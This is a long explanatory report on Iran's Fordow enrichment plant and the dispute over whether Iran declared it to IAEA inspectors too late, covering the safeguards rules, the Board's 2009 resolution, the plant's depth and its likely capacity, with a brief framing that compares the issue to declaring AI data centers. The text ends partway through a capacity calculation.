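# Fordow and the question of when an underground site counts as concealed: nuclear safeguards and AI data centers

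## What must a state declare to nuclear inspectors, and when?

Fordow is a uranium enrichment plant that Iran built inside a mountain near the city of Qom. In September 2009, with construction well advanced, Iran declared the plant to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects civilian nuclear programs. Iran said it chose the mountain because of threats of attack. The IAEA objected to the late notice, inspected the plant for over fifteen years, and lost access when Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. The mountain blocks any view of the plant from above, but a state can report an underground plant in full and let inspectors into every room, while a shed on open ground may hold centrifuges that inspectors don't know about. Deciding whether either site counts as concealed requires knowing what a state must tell inspectors,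 and at what point in a project.

A similar question arises for AI data centers, which house the chips used to train and run AI models. Draft international agreements on AI would have states report large concentrations of these chips, so the drafters must decide whether a buried data center counts as concealed because of its depth or only if the state did not declare it.

### What enrichment does

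Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope (a variant of the element with its own atomic weight) that most reactors and, in practice, all uranium bombs depend on. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to less than 5%, but some research reactors need more. The one in Tehran uses 20% fuel, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026). Weapon designers usually want about 90%. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) classes uranium enriched to 20% or more as "direct use" material, which means that someone could make a nuclear explosive from it without enriching it further. The 60% uranium that Iran has produced is well above that threshold but below the usual weapon grade.

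The standard machine for enriching uranium is the gas centrifuge. Operators turn the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and feed it into a tall cylinder that spins at very high speed. The slightly heavier molecules, which contain uranium-238, concentrate near the wall, and pipes draw off one stream a little richer in uranium-235 and another a little poorer. Each machine enriches the gas very little, so engineers connect many of them in a cascade. The richer stream from each stage goes forward to the next and the poorer stream goes back to the one before, so the share of uranium-235 rises at each stage. At Natanz, Iran's larger enrichment site, each cascade had 164 machines in 2009. Iran designed Fordow for sixteen cascades and about 3,000 machines, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2009).

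An operator can enrich uranium beyond 5% by feeding it through the cascades again, or by connecting the cascades so that one supplies the next. Most of the work of making bomb material is already done by the time uranium reaches 5%. For example, 1,000 atoms of natural uranium include 7 of uranium-235. If a perfect process lost none of the 7, reaching 5% would mean removing 860 atoms of uranium-238, leaving 140 atoms in all. Going from 5% to 20% would remove another 105, from 20% to 60% about 23, and from 60% to 90% only 4. Real plants lose some uranium-235 in the waste, and the work does not track the atom count exactly, but the later steps are still much shorter.

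Inspectors therefore cannot tell a plant's purpose from its machinery. They have to measure what goes in and comes out, and they sample the dust. Particles collected at Natanz by August 2009 showed enrichment of up to 4.4%, within Iran's declared limit of 5%.

An inspectorate that first learns of an enrichment plant when it is already running may have little time to act before the state could make a bomb. The IAEA plans its work around the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material at which it can no longer rule out a bomb. For highly enriched uranium, this is 25 kg of uranium-235. The IAEA estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, which would contain about 264 kg of uranium-235, or some ten significant quantities. The IAEA glossary gives one to three weeks for turning pure compounds of highly enriched uranium into metal bomb parts, and three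 to twelve months if the state starts from uranium containing less than 20% uranium-235. Both estimates assume that the state has already built the necessary workshops and tested the process.

### The safeguards agreement and design information

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, states without nuclear weapons must conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, in which they agree to declare their nuclear material and facilities and let the IAEA verify them. Nearly all such agreements follow the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. A state that signs accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful nuclear activities, whether or not it has reported that material.

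The IAEA and each state negotiate working details in a separate document, the Subsidiary Arrangements, which they can change by mutual consent without amending the safeguards agreement. The model safeguards agreement contains only a general duty to provide design information as early as possible before nuclear material enters a new facility. It leaves the deadlines for reporting new plants to the Subsidiary Arrangements.

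Design information is the state's description of a plant for inspectors. It covers the plant's identity, purpose, capacity and location, the layout of the main equipment, the route nuclear material takes through the building, and the operator's procedures for measuring and recording the material in stock. The state enters this in a standard questionnaire. IAEA staff then review the answers at their desks, a step called design information examination. They check that nothing they need is missing, divide the plant into areas within which they can balance what enters against what leaves, and choose where to measure and where to put cameras and seals. They also list the equipment the plant could not run without.

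After a state submits a plant's design, inspectors visit to check the building against it, a step called design information verification. At Fordow they did this on 26 and 27 October 2009. They looked over every area of the plant, photographed the cascade piping, took environmental samples and assessed the capacity of the various systems. They found mounting pads and pipes in place but no centrifuges, and they confirmed that the plant matched the design Iran had submitted. The IAEA may repeat such visits until it has confirmed that the operator has decommissioned the plant. A matching design does not show what a plant is for, and the IAEA still had questions about Fordow's purpose after the visit.

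### The two versions of Code 3.1

Code 3.1 of the Subsidiary Arrangements sets the deadline for a state to submit design information. The IAEA's Board of Governors, the group of member states that oversees the agency's work, approved a stricter version in 1992.

| | Original Code 3.1 | Modified Code 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| First report on a new plant | Normally no later than 180 days before nuclear material first arrives | As soon as the state decides to build or authorizes building, whichever comes first |
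| Event that fixes the deadline | The planned delivery of nuclear material | The decision itself |
| Duty during earlier construction | None until the 180-day mark | Fuller information at each phase, from project definition to commissioning |
| How it takes effect | As part of the Subsidiary Arrangements | Through an exchange of letters between the IAEA and each state |

The reason for the change was the discovery in 1991 that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons program while a safeguards agreement was in force and IAEA inspectors were visiting regularly. Some of the work took place in buildings next to the ones they were inspecting (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010, *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*). The IAEA and its member states began a long review of the whole system, and the member states quickly made the fixes that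 needed no new treaty. Rosenthal and colleagues rank the 1992 change to design information as the most important of these.

The modified code's value is clearest when a plant is still being built. Suppose satellite pictures and a defector's drawings point to an unfinished enrichment plant with no uranium in it yet. If the state has not declared the plant, it is already in breach of the modified code. Under the original code, it could answer, perhaps truthfully, that it does not have to report the plant yet because the first delivery of uranium is more than 180 days away. Outsiders would have no way to tell whether it ever meant to declare the plant.

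The IAEA glossary applies the same principle to the word "undeclared". A facility still under construction can be undeclared if the state had a duty to notify the IAEA and did not. A building site may therefore be undeclared under the modified code even though the original code would not yet require the state to declare it. This is why the disagreement between Iran and the IAEA over which version bound Iran matters so much.

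In 2009 the IAEA said it wanted early notice of new plants because late notice leaves it less time to plan safeguards and lowers confidence that the state has no other plants under construction. Extra staff and effort can partly make up for the lost time, but confidence is harder to restore because the doubt extends beyond the new plant to the whole country.

### Declared material and undeclared activity

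The IAEA tries to reach two separate conclusions about a state. One is that the state has not diverted the nuclear material it declared. The other is that it has no undeclared nuclear material or activities anywhere on its territory.

The safeguards agreement gives inspectors most of what they need to check declared material. The state keeps accounts, and inspectors compare them with their own measurements, helped by seals and cameras. But on routine inspections they may go only to agreed "strategic points" and to the records. This system is good for checking whether declared uranium is still in place but poor for finding undeclared facilities, a weakness Iraq had exploited.

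The model agreement contains one stronger power, the special inspection. If the IAEA considers the information it has from a state inadequate, it may seek access to information and places beyond the routine ones, though it must first have some idea of where to look. The two sides must consult first, and the IAEA gets its extra access "in agreement with the State". If the state refuses, the dispute can go to the Board of Governors or to arbitration. If the Board decides that an action is essential and urgent, it can call on the state to take it without delay, even if arbitration is under way. The Board cannot force the state to grant access, but if the IAEA remains unable to verify that no nuclear material has gone missing, the Board can report the matter to the UN Security Council.

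The Additional Protocol, whose model text the Board approved in 1997, is meant to supply that idea. A state that accepts it gives the IAEA a much wider declaration, covering research on the nuclear fuel cycle, the manufacture of nuclear equipment, uranium mines, the buildings on each nuclear site, and exports of specialized equipment. Inspectors also gain "complementary access", usually at 24 hours' notice, or two hours for a building on a site they are already visiting. They may use it at declared places to check that nothing undeclared is there, and elsewhere to resolve a question or an inconsistency.

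A secret enrichment plant needs centrifuges, which are made in workshops, and uranium, which comes from a mine and passes through a conversion plant. When a state submits declarations on all of these, the IAEA can compare them with each other and with satellite images and trade records, and inspectors can use any mismatch to decide where to ask for access. *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, an article-by-article American analysis of the protocol, similarly argues that the broader information makes it substantially harder for a state to hide the early stages of a weapons program.

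The protocol has limits. The IAEA may not use it to check every declaration mechanically, and a state may ask for "managed access" to protect commercial secrets or the physical security of a site. Accepting the protocol also doesn't immediately lead to the "broader conclusion", the IAEA's finding that all nuclear material in a state has stayed in peaceful use. For 2024 the IAEA reached that conclusion for 75 of the 137 states that had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and a protocol in force. For 61 others it concluded only that declared material had stayed in peaceful use. The number with the broader conclusion was 75 again for 2025, with evaluation still under way for 63 more, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). The IAEA does not draw the broader conclusion for states without a protocol. Iran stopped applying its protocol in February 2021,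 and the IAEA says that until Iran resumes, it cannot give credible assurance that the country has no undeclared material or activities.

### Depth and hardening in the model agreement

INFCIRC/153 doesn't limit how deep a state may build a nuclear plant or how heavily it may protect one. Its list of design information mentions a plant's site only as "geographic location". It defines a facility by what is done there, so a plant that separates isotopes counts whether it is in a shed or a tunnel.

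Depth doesn't affect the limit on routine inspections either, which rises with the quantity of nuclear material and how close it is to weapons grade. For plants that handle plutonium, or uranium enriched above 5%, the yearly limit is 30 × √E person-days, and never less than 450. E is the plant's stock or yearly throughput, whichever is larger, in "effective kilograms". For uranium enriched to 1% or more, effective kilograms are the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment. A hundred kilograms at 5% comes to 0.25 effective kilograms, and the same weight at 60% comes to 36.

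The IAEA glossary, which has no legal force but records how the inspectorate uses terms, describes concealment as action by a state to lower the chance of detection. Its examples include tampering with cameras and seals, falsifying records, borrowing material from another plant for an inspection, replacing real fuel with dummy fuel, and obstructing inspectors' access, but they do not include building underground.

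Depth can still matter indirectly. When the IAEA decides how often and how closely to inspect a plant, it has to consider how accessible the material is and how far the design makes verification easier. An underground plant would do badly on both criteria if its owner kept inspectors waiting at the entrance, but it might do rather well if it had only two entrances, both guarded and covered by cameras, because there would be few ways to carry anything out.

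A state that fears attack also gets some protection for its secrets. The IAEA must keep what it learns confidential. If the state regards certain design information as especially sensitive, the IAEA must be prepared to examine it on the state's premises and leave the documents there. The state must still show the documents by the same deadline.

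## Was Fordow declared too late?

Iran reported Fordow in a letter to the IAEA dated 21 September 2009. Under the modified Code 3.1, which requires a report as soon as a state decides to build, the letter came about two years late, even by Iran's own account of when it decided. Under the original code, which requires a report 180 days before uranium arrives, the letter probably came about a year early. Iran and the IAEA disagreed about which version applied, and Iran never resolved the IAEA's doubts about when the project began.

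### How the plant came to light

IAEA officials told Iran in October 2009 that commercial satellite images showed construction at the site between 2002 and 2004, and again from 2006 onward. During those years Iran accepted the modified code and then renounced it. It accepted in a letter of 26 February 2003, shortly after outsiders exposed its secret plant at Natanz. On 24 March 2007 the UN Security Council adopted resolution 1747, which repeated its demand that Iran suspend enrichment. The next day an Iranian government spokesman announced on state television that the cabinet had suspended the code in response, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran defiant as UN imposes further sanctions*. On 29 March Iran formally told the IAEA it would "revert" to the 1976 version, and the IAEA asked it the next day to reconsider.

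According to Iran, the mountain then held one of several shelters its Passive Defence Organization had prepared in case of attack. The organization handed the site to the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran in the second half of 2007, and work on the enrichment plant began.

Iran disclosed little in its letter of September 2009. It wrote that it was building a pilot plant to enrich uranium up to 5%, that the basic infrastructure was in place, and that more information would follow in due time. It does not seem to have named the location. In its talking points for the announcement, *Public Points for Qom Disclosure*, the US government wrote only that it had "reason to believe" the letter referred to the site near Qom.

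On 24 September American, British and French intelligence officials briefed the IAEA in Vienna, and on 25 September the leaders of the three countries announced the plant to the press. Crail reported in *Secret Iranian Enrichment Facility Revealed* that President Obama called its size and configuration "inconsistent with a peaceful program". The IAEA asked Iran the same day for a full design questionnaire and for access. Iran agreed to a visit on 4 October, sent a preliminary questionnaire on 18 October and let inspectors in on 26 and 27 October.

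Besides the bare centrifuge mountings, the inspectors found tanks, chemical traps and cold traps (vessels that freeze uranium gas out of the pipes), in place but not yet connected. A separate building held transformers and water chillers. The inspectors judged construction to be at an advanced stage. Iran told them that some of the equipment had come from Natanz and that it could refit the plant for more advanced centrifuges. On 2 October, in Iran Watch's *Statement on Fardoo Nuclear Facility* (2009), an unnamed Iranian political source had claimed that no machinery or equipment had yet reached the site. That was untrue unless Iran moved everything in during the three and a half weeks before the inspection.

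The inspectors may also have lost some evidence in the five weeks between the letter and the visit. *The Fordow Enrichment Plant, aka Al Ghadir*, a 2019 study by Albright, Pabian and Stricker for a Washington research group, describes two halls. The piping in one suited low-enriched uranium. In the other, workers were tearing out the piping and cutting away rock to enlarge the area where uranium enters the cascades, and by the next visit all the piping there was gone. The Iranians said they had forgotten to paint the ceiling and needed bigger ovens for heating the uranium. Some inspectors suspected that Iran had designed this hall to make weapon-grade uranium and was hurriedly converting it. Equipment for highly enriched uranium has to be smaller, because too much of the material in one place can start a chain reaction.

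The IAEA did not mention any of this in its November 2009 report, which confirmed that the plant matched the design Iran had submitted. Both accounts could be true, since Iran filled in the questionnaire in October and could have described the plant as it meant to rebuild it. Albright and colleagues concede that not everyone accepts the inspectors' conclusion and that some evidence contradicts it. But if Iran had reported the plant in 2007, inspectors could have watched both halls being built and would not have had to guess what the second had looked like.

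### What foreign governments knew

The CIA had been watching the mountain since 2006, when Iran moved an anti-aircraft battery there, according to TIME's *CIA Knew About Iran's Secret Nuclear Plant Long Before Disclosure*. Analysts could not tell what Iran was building. Some thought it had to be a nuclear plant, and others warned that it could be a decoy to draw attention from work elsewhere. US officials reached high confidence that the plant was nuclear only in 2009, after the CIA had pooled its findings with British and French intelligence and run covert operations in the area.

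The three governments did not tell the IAEA in the meantime. At the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009), a reporter asked why they had waited until the plant was nearly complete. An official answered that such a building could have several uses early on, and that the governments wanted to wait until nobody could deny it was for centrifuges. They also wanted to use the discovery in talks with Iran. TIME reported that Obama would have revealed the plant in his September speech to the UN General Assembly if Iran had stayed away from the talks planned for the autumn.

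It is less certain that Iran wrote its letter because it knew of the discovery. Officials at the briefing said they had learned before 21 September that Iran knew the secret was out, but would not say how they knew or how Iran had found out. The talking points included only the more cautious claim that fear of exposure "may have" prompted the letter. The journalist Gareth Porter disputed the whole account in *U.S. Story on Iran Nuke Facility Doesn't Add Up* (2009), pointing out that the news stories about it rested on that one briefing.

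The timing fits the American version. By its own dates, Iran had said nothing for two years, then wrote to the IAEA four days before three heads of government went public. Still, the only direct evidence is the word of officials who had an interest in presenting Iran as caught. Iran's motive doesn't affect whether it declared Fordow too late, because both versions of Code 3.1 set a deadline regardless of why a state reports. The motive matters more for guessing whether Iran would have reported Fordow if nobody had found it.

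### When did Iran decide to build?

How late Iran was under the modified code depends on the date of its decision. Iranian officials gave two different dates within a month. Ali Akbar Salehi, head of Iran's atomic energy organization, told reporters at the end of September 2009 that his agency had taken over a military ammunition dump in 2008. The political source of 2 October also said construction had started about a year earlier. In a letter of 28 October, Iran changed the date to the second half of 2007. Both dates fall after March 2007, when Iran renounced the modified code.

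American officials said at the September briefing that construction had begun before Iran stopped accepting the rule. If so, Iran broke the rule while it still accepted it, and rejecting it later is no defense. But when reporters asked when construction had begun, the officials declined to say.

Porter emphasized that refusal in his Inter Press Service article *New Doubt Cast on U.S. Claim Qom Plant is Illicit*. He cited Paul Brannan, a satellite imagery analyst, who thought the site had originally been a military tunnel. Brannan saw some slow construction between June 2004 and March 2005 but said the Iranian military had hundreds of similar tunnels. A picture of digging can therefore show when the work happened without showing what the tunnel was meant to hold.

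Another of Porter's arguments is weaker. In a November 2007 estimate, US intelligence agencies judged that Iran had probably halted its covert enrichment work. *NIE Reveals Qom Facility Followed 2007 Bush Threats* (Global Issues, 2009) argues from this that Iran cannot have started the plant before March 2007. But the agencies were not confident of the site's purpose until 2009, so the fact that they did not mention it in 2007 is poor evidence of when the project began.

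The evidence for an earlier decision is stronger. Several member states told the IAEA that design work on the plant began in 2006. They had also given it details of the design, which the inspectors found to be accurate. This makes their date more credible but does not prove it.

Albright and colleagues studied documents that suggest construction began even earlier. Israel seized the documents in 2018 from an archive in Iran on the Amad Plan, the country's former nuclear weapons program. The researchers date one photograph, of support buildings for an enrichment project called Al Ghadir, to 2004 or earlier. Tunnel diagrams from the archive match the entrances at Fordow. The researchers conclude that construction began as early as 2002, that Iran's stated date of 2007 is false, and that the plant was meant to turn low-enriched uranium into enough weapon-grade material for one or two bombs a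 year.

If the documents are genuine, they make Iran's description of the site as a general shelter very hard to believe. But the archive doesn't show what happened to the project after Iran reorganized the weapons program in 2003. The military might have abandoned a half-built plant, which the atomic energy organization then decided in 2007 to finish. That would be a convenient coincidence for Iran, but the documents don't rule it out.

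Iran could have settled much of this itself. The IAEA asked to see the original engineering drawings and to speak to the project manager and the designers. In February 2010 Iran replied that the IAEA had no mandate to ask questions beyond the safeguards agreement, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2010). The IAEA answered that its questions fell within the agreement, and it had the stronger argument, because it cannot check compliance with a rule about the date of a decision without asking when the decision was made. Dated drawings from late 2007 would have supported Iran's account, and Iran's refusal to produce any counts against it.

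### Counting the delay

The table shows how early or late the letter of 21 September 2009 was on different assumptions.

| Rule | Assumption | Report due | Letter was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified code | Decision in the second half of 2007, as Iran said | July to December 2007 | About 21 to 27 months late |
| Modified code | Decision in 2006, when design work allegedly began | During 2006 | About 33 to 45 months late |
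| Original code | Uranium arrives 18 months after the letter, in March 2011 | September 2010 | About a year early |
| Original code | Uranium arrives in January 2010, the earliest date in US estimates | July 2009 | About 11 weeks late |

Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, told reporters that the rules required six months' notice and that Iran deserved thanks for giving 18. Iran later told the IAEA that it planned to start the plant in 2011. Even if the first uranium had arrived on 1 January 2011, the 180-day deadline would have been 5 July 2010, more than nine months after the letter.

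The last row depends on how fast Iran could have finished the plant. In September 2009, US officials thought it was at least a few months from having all its centrifuges and could not begin enrichment before 2010. If it had opened in January, the letter would have been late even under the original code. But inspectors found unconnected pipes and no centrifuges in October, and still no centrifuges in May 2010. Iran was therefore right that its letter was early if the original code applied.

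The 2006 row also needs a caveat, because a state can begin designing a plant before it decides to build one. If Iran decided to build in 2002, the delay began when it accepted the modified code in February 2003 and lasted more than six and a half years.

### Could Iran return to the original code?

Iran justified its return to the original code by saying that its parliament had never ratified the modified one, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and Relevant Provisions of Security Council* (2007). James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, thought this absurd. He argued in *Iran Violated International Obligations on Qom Facility* (2009) that parliaments do not ratify Subsidiary Arrangements and that Iran had not asked its own to ratify the original ones. Iran also regularly changed these arrangements without a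 vote, for instance to adapt inspections as the plant at Natanz grew. It had accepted a new inspection plan for Natanz, including unannounced visits, on 22 March 2007, a week before it told the IAEA that the modified code lacked ratification.

The Iranian political source contradicted Acton, claiming that parliament had ratified the original Code 3.1 in 1976. Even if it had, that doesn't help Iran much, because Article 39 of Iran's safeguards agreement, which parliament did ratify, lets the government and the IAEA change the arrangements by agreement without amending the treaty. They did so in 2003, and Iran then applied the modified code for four years without a parliamentary vote.

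Iran also meant the suspension as a response to a Security Council resolution that it saw as an attempt to deprive it of its treaty rights, according to Iran Watch's *Iran Will No Longer Report New Nuclear Plants During Their Initial Stages* (2007). The Permanent Mission of Iran to the IAEA's *Communication Dated 5 March 2014 Received from the Permanent Mission* (2014) described Iran's use of the modified code as voluntary all along. Consistent with this, Iran's September 2009 letter presented the notice as a gesture of cooperation and did not acknowledge any legal duty to give it.

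The IAEA replied that Article 39 requires agreement for any change, and that the safeguards agreement has no procedure for suspending a provision. Porter argued that Article 39 restricts changes to the arrangements but does not mention withdrawal, and that the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a state to withdraw from a provision that can be separated from the rest of a treaty. In *The Qom Enrichment Facility* (2010), Daniel Joyner, a law professor generally sympathetic to Iran's position, reads the convention the other way. He accepts that if the arrangements are a treaty, one party normally cannot end or suspend them alone.

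The IAEA has the better argument. A duty to report early would achieve little if a state could drop it shortly before it had something to report. By its own dates, Iran assigned Fordow to the enrichment program three to nine months after it renounced the modified code. In 2009, every other state with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive safeguards agreement was applying that code. The same dispute arose again in 2021, when Iran stopped applying it a second time.

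### Was the late notice a breach of the safeguards agreement?

In Iran's defense, Joyner doubts that either version of the Subsidiary Arrangements is legally binding. Whether a document is a treaty depends on what the parties intended. The safeguards agreement required Iran to complete its constitutional procedures before the agreement or any amendment could take effect, but it set no such requirement for the arrangements, even though Iran's constitution requires parliament to approve international agreements. Joyner infers that Iran saw the arrangements as working guidelines.

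Joyner's argument conflicts with Iran's. Iran claimed that the modified code would not bind it until ratified, and that the original code was still in force. Joyner thinks neither code is binding, and that Iran's only duty was to provide design information "as early as possible" before nuclear material enters a new plant, as Article 42 of the agreement requires. No material had entered Fordow, so he thinks Iran probably met that duty.

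Andreas Persbo, a lawyer who worked on arms control verification, disagreed in *Acton vs Joyner* (2010). He argued that the safeguards agreement would be meaningless without the arrangements, because so many of its articles depend on them for their content, and that the arrangements enter into force like any other contract. Persbo's reading fits the text better. Under Article 39, Iran and the IAEA "shall make" the arrangements, which is an odd way to describe optional guidance. One would also expect technical rules that the parties need to update often to have no ratification step. Joyner thought outsiders could not settle the matter without documents that he believed were still confidential.

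Even if the arrangements bind, violating them may not breach the safeguards agreement itself. The IAEA's legal adviser, Johan Rautenbach, addressed this in March 2009, six months before Fordow became public. The Board had asked him about Iran's failure to report a planned power reactor at Darkhovin and to update the design information for a research reactor at Arak. In his *Statement by the Legal Adviser* (2009), he found both failures inconsistent with Iran's obligations under the Subsidiary Arrangements. But he thought it "difficult to conclude" that following the original code was in itself a breach of the safeguards agreement "as such".

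His first reason was that Article 42 is broadly worded, and the IAEA had accepted the 180-day rule as satisfying it for about 22 years before the Board changed the rule in 1992. His second was that many states had no duty as strict as the modified code. These included more than 60 states with so little nuclear material that only a reduced form of safeguards applied to them.

His reasoning also applies to Fordow, and it is the strongest point in Iran's favor. For two decades the IAEA had accepted 180 days as meeting the requirement to report "as early as possible", so it could hardly call the same interval a breach of that requirement, even though Iran could have written in 2007 and instead stayed silent for two years. Iran did break the stricter rule it had accepted in 2003, but the case that it also broke the underlying treaty by reporting late is weak.

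Rautenbach was firmer about access. He held that Iran had violated the safeguards agreement by refusing to let inspectors check the design of the Arak reactor, because the IAEA's right to verify a design it has received does not depend on how far construction has progressed. At Fordow in October 2009, however, Iran gave inspectors access to every area of the plant.

### What the Board decided

Some commentators wanted the IAEA to treat the late notice as formal "non-compliance", the term in the IAEA's founding statute for a violation that goes to the Security Council. Ford argued in *More Iranian Safeguards Violations* (2009) that the statute leaves no discretion, because it says the Board "shall report" non-compliance. Rautenbach had taken the opposite view in March, writing that the term has no special definition and does not oblige the Board to act. The statute's wording favors Rautenbach,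 because the Board has to report non-compliance "which it finds to have occurred", so it must first make a finding.

Ford bet that the Board would not report the matter at all. He lost the bet a week later, on 27 November 2009, when the Board adopted a resolution and asked the IAEA's Director General to send it to the Security Council. The UN Secretary-General passed on the full text as an attachment to *Letter dated 7 December 2009 from the Secretary-General* (Ban, 2009).

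The Board called Iran's silence until September 2009 "inconsistent with" the Subsidiary Arrangements, as Rautenbach had. It kept the word "breach" for a different charge, that Iran had built an enrichment plant while obliged to suspend all enrichment. The Security Council had demanded that suspension since 2006, so Iran would have been at fault on this charge even if it had reported Fordow on the day it decided to build. Iran called the Council's resolutions illegal, but a state cannot cancel a binding resolution by rejecting it, so the Board's position was much stronger on this point.

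The resolution contained no formal finding of non-compliance, though the Board had made one against Iran in 2005 for earlier failures. Mark Fitzpatrick, a nonproliferation specialist quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *The Vienna-New York Two-Step* (2009), thought the Board should have made another. He suspected that the drafters left it out to win more votes and to preserve a small chance of a deal on fuel for Tehran's research reactor.

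The Board also agreed with the IAEA that Iran's declaration of Fordow lowered confidence that Iran had no other undeclared plants. It asked Iran to confirm that it had not decided to build any, and urged it to stop construction at Qom and return to the modified code.

Iran had already complained, with some justification, that other governments were condemning it for an act of openness. If every new declaration counts as evidence of further secrets, a state with an undeclared plant has less reason to come forward. But the suspicion of further secrets came from the timing of Iran's declaration. Had Iran reported the plant in 2007, the IAEA would have learned of one planned plant. Because Iran waited until 2009, when the piping was already installed, the IAEA also learned that Iran could bring an enrichment plant close to completion without the inspectors' knowledge, and that Iran believed it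 was entitled to do so.

Iran's reassurances did not remove that doubt. In October 2009, Iran told the IAEA that it had no other undeclared nuclear facilities under construction or in operation, and that it would report any future ones "according to Iran's obligations". Iran interpreted those obligations as starting 180 days before uranium arrived, so it could have started building another plant the following week and left it unreported for years without breaking its promise. When the IAEA asked in December 2009 about reports that Iran planned ten more enrichment plants, Iran replied that it would provide the required information "if necessary".

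## Did the threat of attack justify building inside a mountain?

Iran explained its choice of site in a letter to the IAEA on 28 October 2009, the day after inspectors finished their first visit to Fordow. According to the extract in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009), Iran wrote that threats of military attack had grown, that Natanz was among the threatened targets, and that it had set up "contingency centers" for various organizations and activities. The Atomic Energy Organization of Iran therefore asked the Passive Defence Organization for one of the centers, to hold a "contingency enrichment plant" that could keep enriching uranium if someone bombed Natanz. Iran uses "passive defense" to mean making a site hard to destroy, for example by putting it under rock, rather than shooting at the attacker.

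Iranian officials had been making this argument for a month. PBS (2009) reported that Salehi, the head of the atomic energy organization, spoke of a "contingency plant" in late September, and IPS reported that he also called Fordow "a small version of Natanz". BASIC's *Iran update* reported that Saeed Jalili, Iran's nuclear negotiator, described Fordow as a back-up in case a foreign attack destroyed the country's other nuclear sites.

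The threat of attack could justify Fordow only if it was real. Even then, it might justify building the site inside a mountain but not waiting two years to tell the IAEA about it.

### Was the threat real?

Israel had bombed reactors in the region before. In June 1981 its aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor near Baghdad. Iraq had accepted IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear activities. In *Resolution 487 (1981)*, the UN Security Council condemned the attack and noted the IAEA's testimony that these safeguards had worked satisfactorily up to then. In September 2007 Israel destroyed a building in the Syrian desert that the IAEA later judged was very likely an undeclared reactor. By Iran's account, its atomic energy organization took over the Fordow site also in the second half of 2007.

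The United States was also making threats. In December 2006 American news media reported that the United States was sending a second aircraft carrier group to the Persian Gulf as a message to Iran. An article on Common Dreams (2009) describes this as one of several moves by the Bush administration to convince Iran that an attack on its nuclear sites was a serious possibility. Iran renounced the modified Code 3.1 three months after those reports. The bombing of June 2025 showed that such an attack could happen.

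Ford dismissed the fear of attack as the latest part of a story Iran told to explain away years of secrecy. His objection is about Iran's motives and doesn't make the danger any less real. A state with a secret weapons program would have more reason to fear bombing than one with a peaceful program. If the archive documents Albright and colleagues studied are genuine, Iran first dug the tunnels for a plant to make weapon-grade uranium, and it would have wanted rock over that plant too. The threat therefore helps explain why Iran chose a mountain, but it is no evidence of what Iran meant to do inside.

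Iran had also brought some of the danger on itself. Ivanka Barzashka and Ivan Oelrich, analysts at the Federation of American Scientists, pointed out in Nuclear Engineering International that nobody was threatening Natanz over its civilian uses. Foreign governments worried that it could make bomb material, and they worried more because Iran had originally built it in secret.

### How much protection did the mountain give?

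Fordow is in a tunnel complex on an air-defended base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. But the US government judged in its *Q&A on the Qom Enrichment Facility* that Iran's civilian atomic energy organization was in charge of developing the plant. The location is weak evidence of a military purpose, because a state would also put a civilian plant on a military base if it expected someone to bomb it.

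Published estimates of the plant's depth differ by tens of meters. JINSA's *How bunker buster bombs work* cites an estimate of 60 to 90 meters from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute. RUSI's *What is the zone of immunity?* gives 80 meters, and The New Arab's *Why only US bunker-buster bombs can strike Iran's Fordow nuclear facility* (2025) gives 80 to 90. Yaakov Katz put it at "close to 100 meters" in *Barak: Iran's nuclear program nearing 'immunity zone'*. Some of the difference may come from the shape of the mountain, since the thickness of rock above a long hall changes with the slope.

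Even by the lowest estimate, Fordow was too deep for Israel's bombs. Israel has 2,000-pound and 5,000-pound bunker busters, which penetrate earth, rock or concrete before exploding. Only the United States has the 30,000-pound Massive Ordnance Penetrator, and RUSI's analyst wasn't certain that even this bomb would damage a target 80 meters down. CSIS's *Options for Targeting Iran's Fordow Nuclear Facility* also concluded that Israel could not destroy the plant on its own. Natanz is also underground but much shallower. In their 2009 *Critique of Recent Bulletin of Atomic Scientists article*, Albright and Brannan expected an air attack to destroy Natanz, but at Fordow they expected bombs to hit the tunnel entrances and leave the plant with a good chance of surviving.

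Building inside a mountain was therefore a sensible response to the threat Iran described, and no safeguards rule forbade it. But Iran told inspectors in October 2009 that Natanz would assemble Fordow's centrifuges and decontaminate its equipment, so an attack on Natanz would have cut off that help just when Fordow had to take over. Fordow might have run for a while on the centrifuges already installed, but as Iran described it in 2009, it could not fully replace Natanz.

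### What could 3,000 centrifuges make?

American officials objected more to the plant's size than to its location inside a mountain. At the White House briefing in September 2009, one of them said that 3,000 centrifuges made no commercial sense but were "the right size" for a bomb or two a year.

Separative work units (SWU) measure an enrichment plant's capacity to separate uranium's two main isotopes. FAS's *Calculating Output of the New Iranian Uranium Enrichment Plant* compares a plant to a pump of fixed power, which can raise a lot of water a short way or a little water a long way. A power reactor needs many tonnes of slightly enriched uranium, while a bomb needs only tens of kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

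The calculation needs four figures:

- **Number of machines:** about 3,000, from the IAEA's inspection. Sixteen cascades of the size used at Natanz would hold only 2,624, so the round number slightly overstates what Fordow could do.
- **Output of each machine:** about 0.8 SWU a year for the IR-1, Iran's first-generation centrifuge, according to Iran Watch's *Iran's Centrifuges*.
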